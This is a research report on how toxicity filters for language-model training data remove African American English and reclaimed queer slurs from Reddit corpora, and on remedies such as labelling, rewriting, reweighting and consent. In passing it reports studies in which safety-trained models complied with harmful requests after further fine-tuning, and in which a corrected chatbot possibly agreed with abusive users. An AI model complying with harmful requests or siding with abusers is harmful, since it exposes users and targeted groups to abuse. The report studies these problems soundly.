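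Raising the threshold for AAE keeps 135 more harmless comments, but also 30 more abusive ones. Abuse then makes up 5.5% of the remaining AAE comments (50 of 905), up from 2.7% (20 of 740). If the added abusive comments mostly insult Black women, the group that benefits from the change also suffers much of the harm. Lowering the threshold for White-aligned English also equalises the rates, but it deletes another 135 harmless comments and doesn't help AAE speakers.

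These drawbacks depend on the kind of bias. If the classifier only added the same amount to every AAE comment's score, raising the AAE threshold by that amount would remove the bias, and both error rates would match the White-aligned ones. In the example, the classifier is also worse at distinguishing abusive from harmless comments in AAE, so no AAE threshold can match both White-aligned error rates unless the classifier itself improves.

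A developer would also need to know which comments are in AAE and which are harmless. Jae Yeon Kim and colleagues, in a 2020 study cited by Khalid and colleagues, reported that AAE tweets in one widely used dataset were 3.7 times as likely to be labelled hateful or abusive. If some of those labels are wrong, a developer who uses them to equalise error rates will count harmless comments as abuse and set the AAE threshold too low.

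### Written definitions

Developers can also give a language model a written policy and ask it to apply the policy to each comment. They can correct the policy by editing a sentence, without new labels or retraining. Running a large model on billions of comments would cost far more than running fastText, but a developer could limit it to rechecking the comments that fastText flags. This would restore some comments that fastText had flagged wrongly, but it would not catch the hostile comments that fastText had missed.

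Chance and Chang tested written definitions on the 300 posts in their audit. For ShieldGemma, they added to the hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed slurs rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

Most of this gain came from ShieldGemma becoming more lenient. The model gives each post a probability of breaking the policy, and Chance and Chang counted a post as reclaimed unless that probability was above 0.5. The added statement lowered the average probability by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model was more likely to let through posts of both kinds. Chance and Chang conclude that it got no better at telling the two apart and became more likely to miss real abuse.

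F1 rewards leniency here because about 59% of the posts were reclaimed. A program that called every post reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be

2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74

That is higher than ShieldGemma's improved score, although the program cannot tell a greeting from an insult.

The larger drop for reclaimed posts could still mean that ShieldGemma separated reclaimed from derogatory uses slightly better, or that more of the reclaimed posts started with middling scores, which have more room to fall. To find out, researchers could check how often a randomly chosen reclaimed post scores lower than a randomly chosen derogatory one, with and without the added statement.

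Definitions also raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Some of the improvement may come from another instruction in the same prompt, which told these models to assume, as the human annotators had, that the author belonged to the group. When the models explained their answers, they repeated words from the definitions whichever label they chose, which suggests that they had learned to justify decisions more than to make them. Chance and Chang tested only one set of definitions, and examples from the community might work better.

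In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that a written policy cannot control a model's decisions by itself. Models are supposed to prioritize their maker's instructions over those of other developers. If the maker has trained a model to treat every slur as harmful, adding a sentence about reclaimed use to the policy may not change that. Neumann and colleagues also warn that volunteers who hand moderation over to a model will lose the expertise they gain from making decisions, and may start rewording their rules to suit the model. They recommend using models only to help people make decisions.

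### Removing words instead of comments

A filter that makes mistakes does less damage if each mistake removes less text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares filtering single tokens with filtering whole documents. The filters targeted medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge such as how to make biological weapons, and were not designed to remove offensive language.

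Researchers trained a classifier to judge each token from the words on both sides of it, then tried two ways of filtering. With loss masking, the language model reads a flagged token as part of the text but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did. It also removed medical ability far more thoroughly in the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and as well as the document-filtered model with about 1/30.

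Loss masking could preserve Reddit stories that quote a slur. In one comment, the writer's father called her a dyke and her aunt drove two hours to fetch her. Dolma's filter might delete the sentence with the slur. Masking only the slur would keep the full story in the training data, and a model could learn to predict every word except "dyke".

Rathi and Radford point out that toxic text is much harder to recognise than medical text, because toxic comments mostly consist of words that also appear in harmless ones. "Those people were never fit to live among us" contains no single offensive token, so a classifier would have to flag most of the sentence. If the classifier flagged "dyke" every time, a model trained on the filtered data would never learn to write about a dyke march.

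The filtered models in the same study could still tell medical text from other text, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without slurs might similarly recognise that a word is a slur but be worse at telling an insult from a friendly greeting. If a website used that model for moderation, it could make the same mistakes as a blocklist.

### Publishing what a filter removes

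These improvements will not convince outsiders who cannot check the results. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish their word lists and report how often each list flags content about different groups. Ungless and colleagues also want developers to justify their choice of filter, test it for bias and publish a datasheet explaining what the dataset contains and what it is for. Soldaini and colleagues published Dolma's list of excluded subreddits, but not removal rates by group.

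Measuring these rates takes little work. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 harmless comments from subreddits for transgender people, and the filter flags 80 of them. The estimated false positive rate is 8%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. If checking a comment takes 30 seconds, one person can check all 1,000 in just over eight hours. A developer can find a large bias this way without reading every comment the filter removes, which would take far longer.

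Publishing the removed comments themselves would let researchers look for errors the developer hadn't thought of. But it would also put coming-out stories and questions about sexual health into one searchable file, along with a great deal of abuse. Some users may have since deleted their comments. Ungless and colleagues warn that compiling labelled data about queer people may not be safe. For social media data in general, they recommend storing only post IDs, so that deleted posts drop out of future use. On Reddit, this will mostly help researchers who have the company's permission to look the posts up, because Reddit is closing public access to its Data API.

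A table of how many comments each rule removed from each subreddit would be safer, as long as it left out very small subreddits. Researchers could use it to decide where to look for mistakes, though it wouldn't show which removals were wrong.

Developers may also worry that publishing a filter's rules makes it easier to evade. Neumann and colleagues suggest that some moderators may not want to disclose their instructions to AI systems for this reason. Evasion is less of a concern for a training corpus, because people wrote most of the comments before the filter existed.

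### Consulting the people affected

Developers can't decide what a filter should keep from figures alone. Stranisci and colleagues argue that developers should ask members of affected groups how a training corpus represents them. Ungless and colleagues add that this should happen before important decisions are made, while people can still object to the project or change it. They also want developers to pay participants fairly and to remember that a company and a marginalised community don't negotiate as equals.

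Developers could prevent some simple mistakes by consulting communities early. The moderators of a subreddit about recovery from surgery could have told Dolma's developers that its members tag photographs of wounds as NSFW, so the tag is a poor guide to the rest of the discussion. But a developer can't talk to the members of thousands of subreddits, and moderators already do a lot of unpaid work. Kachwala and colleagues cite an estimate that the work of Reddit's volunteer moderators was worth more than $3.4 million in 2020. A developer could start with the subreddits that lose the most text and pay the people who help.

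It is also unclear who should speak for a group. Moderators know their subreddit well, but its members may not have chosen them, and people who left Reddit because of harassment have no say there. Lesbians who dislike the word "dyke" and lesbians who hold marches under that name can both reasonably claim to represent the community. Chance and colleagues ask whose reclamation practices should take precedence, and see moderation moving towards personalised systems. Such systems can let each user of a website choose what to see, but a developer who filters a corpus has to keep or delete each comment for everyone.

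Some of the people consulted may want the filter to delete more. Ungless and colleagues point to the Indigenous data sovereignty movement, which holds that marginalised peoples should control the data collected about them. Members of a support group might agree that their comments are harmless and would improve a model, but still not want a company to train on them.

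## Keeping, labelling, rewriting or adding text

Even an accurate filter can only keep or delete text. Developers can instead keep offensive text with a label, rewrite it, or add more text by and about the groups that filters affect. They can also leave the corpus broad and correct the model after pretraining.

### Labelling offensive text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a classifier to score every sentence of the training data and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. They call this conditional training. In the comment "My dad called me a dyke and threw my bag into the yard. My aunt drove two hours to fetch me," the first sentence would get the "bad" marker and the second the "good" one. The model would train on both sentences, so its training text would still include the reason the aunt came. When people use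 the finished model, the developer starts the text with the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed that marker in training.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a public corpus. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the outputs was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the one trained with markers, which is 92% lower. The model with markers did about as well as the ordinary one on tests of language understanding. It also beat a model trained on filtered text, but that model was trained on the remaining documents more than once to reach the same number of tokens, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The classifier Detoxify supplied both the labels and the toxicity scores, which could make the fall in toxicity look larger than it is.

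Labelling helps a model read such text more than it helps the model write it. Suppose a corpus has 10 million sentences, and the classifier marks 500,000 of them "bad". "Dyke march" appears in 1,000 sentences, of which the classifier wrongly marks 900. A model trained on the whole corpus without labels would use the phrase about once in 10,000 sentences. A model trained with the labels and prompted for "good" text would imitate the other 9.5 million sentences, where the phrase appears 100 times, or once in 95,000. A model trained after the "bad" sentences were deleted would use the phrase just as rarely.

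*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google used Perspective API's scores to add markers to part of the training data for PaLM 2, a large language model.

Labels seem to work best when the model sees them from the start. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that when researchers introduced labels to a model that had already trained on ordinary text, the model became noticeably less capable and its outputs got worse for the first 100 million tokens.

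Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a single warning tag instead of two markers. They inserted it at 5% of the positions in unsafe web passages and never in safe ones. As the finished model writes, a program checks how likely each possible continuation is to lead to the tag and discards the riskier half. They tested how often models with 1.7 billion parameters complied with harmful requests after further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. Rewritten text and lessons about harm had already lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, and adding the tags lowered it to about 8%. A model trained with the tags only in fine-tuning complied with about 30%, but it apparently also lacked the rewritten text, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Many of the requests concerned topics such as fraud and malware, so these figures are weak evidence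 about slurs.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a newer version of the idea. An invented marker appears beside unsafe text in the training data, but the model is never trained to predict the marker. After fine-tuning on risky advice, this model behaved much more safely than an otherwise identical one trained to predict the marker, though the researchers don't know why.

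### A test on rejected Reddit comments

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, ran the most relevant experiment, because they used Reddit comments that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. They took OLMo 1B, a small model trained on Dolma, shortly before the end of its pretraining. In its last 4 billion tokens, they replaced about 5% of the text with rejected comments from 2023. Dolma's classifier had scored each sentence in these comments:

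| Score | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | 97 million | 46% |
| 0.0001 to 0.99 | 81 million | 38% |
| Above 0.99 | 34 million | 16% |

Nearly half of the text in the rejected comments was therefore in sentences that the classifier itself rated as almost certainly harmless.

Wang and colleagues changed what the model learned from each sentence instead of adding markers. In one version, they applied loss masking to every sentence with a toxicity score above 0.0001, so the model processed it as context but was not trained to predict it. In the other, they penalised the model for giving a high probability to words in sentences that scored above 0.99. Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained on the same comments in the usual way, and generated much less toxic text. Training only on the harmless sentences did not improve recognition.

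The penalty also made the model worse at predicting ordinary Reddit conversation. On harmless comments that the models hadn't seen, perplexity was 17.91 with the penalty and 17.14 with masking. Wang and colleagues point out that penalties are more sensitive to false positives than masking is. If the classifier gives a friendly use of "dyke" a score above 0.99, masking only stops the model from learning to write that sentence, while a penalty trains the model not to write it.

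The main weakness of every labelling method is that it relies on the same classifiers as filtering. Rathi and Radford found that randomly flipping labels made data filtering substantially worse, and classifiers' errors about AAE aren't random. If a classifier repeatedly marks harmless AAE as "bad", the model may learn that the dialect is bad, whereas deleting the text would only have kept the model from learning the dialect. Xu and colleagues expected their findings about minority voices to recur wherever developers control what a model writes. Wang and colleagues didn't report results by dialect or group, so nobody knows whether this happened in the Reddit test.

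### Rewriting offensive text

Arnett and colleagues propose rewriting for a corpus of old books and newspapers, where deleted text is hard to replace. Their classifier gives each text 0 to 3 points for violence and for each of four kinds of discrimination (by race or origin, gender, religion, and disability). If the total is 7 or more, the language model Llama 3.1 rewrites the text. Texts that score 4 to 6 in total, or 3 in one category and 0 in the others, get a content warning explaining what is wrong with them. The rest stay as they are.

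When a text contained only hatred, Llama rewrote it to express the opposite view. A model trained on the rewritten corpus could misrepresent what people wrote in the nineteenth century. Arnett and colleagues tested their classifier but didn't report training a language model on that corpus.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, did train models on rewritten text. They used a collection of hateful statements, and had a language model write 18 candidate versions of each one while suppressing words typical of toxic text. A program then chose the candidate with the highest score:

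score = 0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity to the original

They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 640 of the rewritten texts. The share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 54% to 18%. The outputs also became much less varied, with the proportion of distinct two-word phrases, for example, falling from 0.43 to 0.22. This was a short round of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what pretraining on billions of rewritten comments would do.

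The scoring formula would work badly on a reclaimed slur. Suppose one version of the comment about the dyke march keeps the word and has a toxicity of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.98, which gives it a score of 0.54. Another version, "Went to my first march today", has a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.75. Its score of 0.85 is higher, although it no longer mentions lesbians.

Some of the published rewrites have this fault. In one, the model removed the word "black" from a rude remark about noisy Black women but left the rudeness. In another, it replaced a slur for Jews with "Jews" and left the claim that they are in control. The new sentence is just as antisemitic, but a word list would no longer catch it. In a third, a complaint about foreigners became a statement that foreigners don't bother the writer.

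Maini and colleagues rewrote web text on a much larger scale, producing 100 billion tokens. One original page described a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth and said that the victims were Black. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. It mentions racism, but the excerpt in their paper leaves out the city, the date and the victims' race, and adds trees that aren't in the original.

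### Whether the speaker's meaning survives

Dorn and colleagues explain that a slur both classifies someone as a member of a group and expresses the speaker's attitude to that group. Replacing "dyke" with "lesbian" in "dyke march" keeps the classification but loses the attitude, which here is pride. It also gets the event's name wrong. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) describes reclaiming a word as a form of defiance against those who used it as an insult, and gives the example of activists who took back "queer" in the late twentieth century. Replacing every "queer" in a corpus with "gay" would remove all trace of that reclamation.

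Rewriting AAE in standard English can also change its meaning. "He be working out" means he works out regularly, but a careless rewrite as "he is working out" would mean he is doing it now. Tone is even easier to lose. *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020) instructed its human translators to delete emoticons and gave "That's funny" as a translation of "lol".

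*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) had people judge whether text rewritten from African American English into standard English, or the reverse, kept its meaning and, separately, whether it kept its tone. Language models routinely failed on both, according to a summary in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026).

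Newer models may do better. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a Gemini 3 model to put 17,479 tweets into standard English. Three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 of them, and in 91.3% of cases all three gave the same answer about whether the meaning had survived. This figure measures how often the speakers agreed, not how often the meaning survived. Six language models then labelled the tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and the two versions got different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of these differences may come from the models' bias against the dialect, and others from changes in the translation.

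Even a perfect translation wouldn't help a model learn AAE, because the dialect would no longer be in the corpus. Rewriting can preserve some information about a group, but like deletion, it removes the group's own writing.

### Adding text and giving it more weight

The remaining option is to add more minority writing to the corpus. BigScience, an international research collaboration, did something similar for languages when it built the ROOTS corpus for its model BLOOM in 2022. Participants proposed and documented sources in languages they knew. These sources supplied about 62% of the text, and the rest came from a web crawl. Arnett and colleagues note that BigScience filtered out texts with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam. Unlike C4's blocklist, such a rule doesn't delete a long page because of one word.

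In BigScience, people chose the sources for a very large corpus, but they chose by language, which is easier than choosing by group. People can recognise Swahili on sight, but to find English text by gay men they have to rely on subreddits and remarks like "my husband and I". Searching for AAE with a dialect model would bring in many song lyrics and lists of artists, as it did in C4.

Restoring chosen subreddits is simpler. Dolma's developers could take support groups off the exclusion list and filter their posts one by one. They could also lower the minimum score and length for those subreddits to include short, kind replies.

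Relaxing filters may harm model quality less than developers fear. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on web text filtered to different degrees. One widely used pipeline keeps only 2.1% of the original text, while some of its rules keep 28% to 50% when applied alone. The researchers found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to the looser filtering. However, they studied low-quality text rather than abuse.

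Wang and colleagues' experiment also suggests that restoring filtered Reddit text may help a model predict harmless comments. OLMo 1B had a perplexity of 18.78 on harmless Reddit comments, which fell to 17.19 when its final training included the harmless sentences from rejected comments. Any additional Reddit text might have had the same effect, since the researchers didn't compare these sentences with comments that had passed the filter.

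If a developer can't get more text, they can count the existing text more heavily, either by repeating it or by making the model learn more from it each time. C4's blocklist removed 42% of AAE pages, so 580 of every 1,000 remained. To bring the total back to 1,000, each would have to count

1 / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 1.72 times

White-aligned pages also lost 6.2%, so restoring only the original ratio between the two would take a weight of 0.938 / 0.58, or 1.62. AAE would still be rare with either weight, since even 1.72 would raise its share of C4 only from 0.07% to 0.12%. Raising it to 1% would mean counting each AAE page about 14 times.

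Giving the surviving pages extra weight restores the amount of text but not its variety. Suppose 50 of the original 1,000 pages contained a reclaimed slur, and the blocklist removed all 50. Counting each surviving page 1.72 times adds no reclaimed slurs, because none of those pages contains one. Weighting corrects a loss only if the surviving pages resemble the deleted ones, and the pages a blocklist deletes differ from the rest in vocabulary.

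Repeating text in the training data also makes a model more likely to memorise it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developers removed duplicates for this reason. Memorisation is mostly a copyright problem for song lyrics, but it could expose the writer of a coming-out story.

### Consent and exposure in support communities

A teenager who asks a public subreddit how to tell her parents she is gay is writing for people who have been through the same thing, although anyone can read her post. Ungless and colleagues point out that people write texts for one purpose and developers reuse them for another. They add that developers often use marginalised people's data without consent or payment.

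Pseudonyms offer limited protection. A post that mentions the writer's age, small town, church and brother's job can identify her to anyone who knows the family. Korbak and colleagues note that language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, so a model could repeat those details to a stranger long after she has deleted the post.

Wang and colleagues tested a partial solution on fictional authors. They masked the authors' names in the training text so that a model could learn facts about a person without learning to write the name. The model gave a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. It still answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training. This could protect someone whose full name appears in a thread. It wouldn't protect the teenager, because the model would still learn the facts that identify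 her.

A developer could ask permission instead. The moderators could post a notice, and the developer could use only comments from members who agree, removing any that those members later delete. This would produce far less text and favour members who are already out and feel safe, though frightened members may ask the questions that a model most needs to handle well. Members who agree also can't consent for the people they write about, such as a girlfriend or parents.

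### Correcting the finished model

A developer can also pretrain on a broad corpus that includes abuse, then train the model to behave well using example answers or people's preferences between answers. Li and colleagues' results with 4chan text suggest that a model pretrained on some abuse may be easier to correct this way.

The main danger is that the correction doesn't last. In Maini and colleagues' tests, all the models refused nearly every harmful request after safety training. Further training on harmless school mathematics then made the ordinary model comply with 38.8% of these requests. Correction also seems to work less well than labelling the text from the start. When Korbak and colleagues switched to labelled text halfway through training, the model ended up more toxic than one that had seen labels throughout.

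Later training can change how a model uses what it knows, including its knowledge of a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that all six models it tested preferred to continue AAE text in standard English. For each model, the researchers calculated the average difference between its internal activity on the AAE and standard versions of thousands of tweets. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it was running moved it towards continuing in AAE, with about twice the improvement of the next best method. Since this required no training, the models must already have learned a good deal of AAE. The same method could do little for a model whose developers had filtered the dialect out.

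Later training can also introduce bias. The same paper cites studies showing that reward models, which score answers during preference training, favour standard English, and that prejudice against AAE speakers persists after developers have reduced openly racist output.

Black users differ on whether they want a model to write in African American English (AAE), which is an argument for deciding this after pretraining. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators mostly disagreed that AAE text from a chatbot would be offensive. But *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* reports that African American users of AI writing tools felt alienated both when the tools failed to recognise AAE and when they tried to imitate it. A developer can let each user choose, provided that the model has learned the dialect.

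### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Offensive output | Minority text | Cost | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Much lower in small models | Model reads it, but may avoid writing it | A classifier score for every sentence | No better than ordinary training |
| Rewriting | Much lower after fine-tuning | Keeps some facts, loses the writer's voice | A language model rewrites all flagged text | Also changes people's words without asking |
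| Adding | Could rise | Supplies missing text | People must find and check sources | Greatest exposure, unless writers agree |
| Later correction | Lower, but can wear off | Adds very little | Developers usually do it anyway | No better than ordinary training |

Rewriting takes the most computation per comment, but it is still feasible. Llama took 205 minutes to label 100,000 texts on one graphics processor, while Arnett and colleagues' classifier took 5 minutes. If rewriting were as fast as labelling with Llama, one processor could rewrite 5% of Dolma's 377 million Reddit documents in about four weeks.

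Researchers have tested labelling and later correction most directly on Reddit data. Wang and colleagues used comments that a real filter had rejected, though they masked sentences rather than labelling them. Baheti and colleagues corrected DialoGPT with safe Reddit replies, which made it less offensive but possibly more inclined to agree with abusive users. Wang and colleagues' comparison with harmless sentences is the only Reddit evidence here on adding text, and the rewriting experiments did not use Reddit text. Neither Reddit study measured whether the model got better or worse at handling AAE or queer slang. Wang and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run that test.
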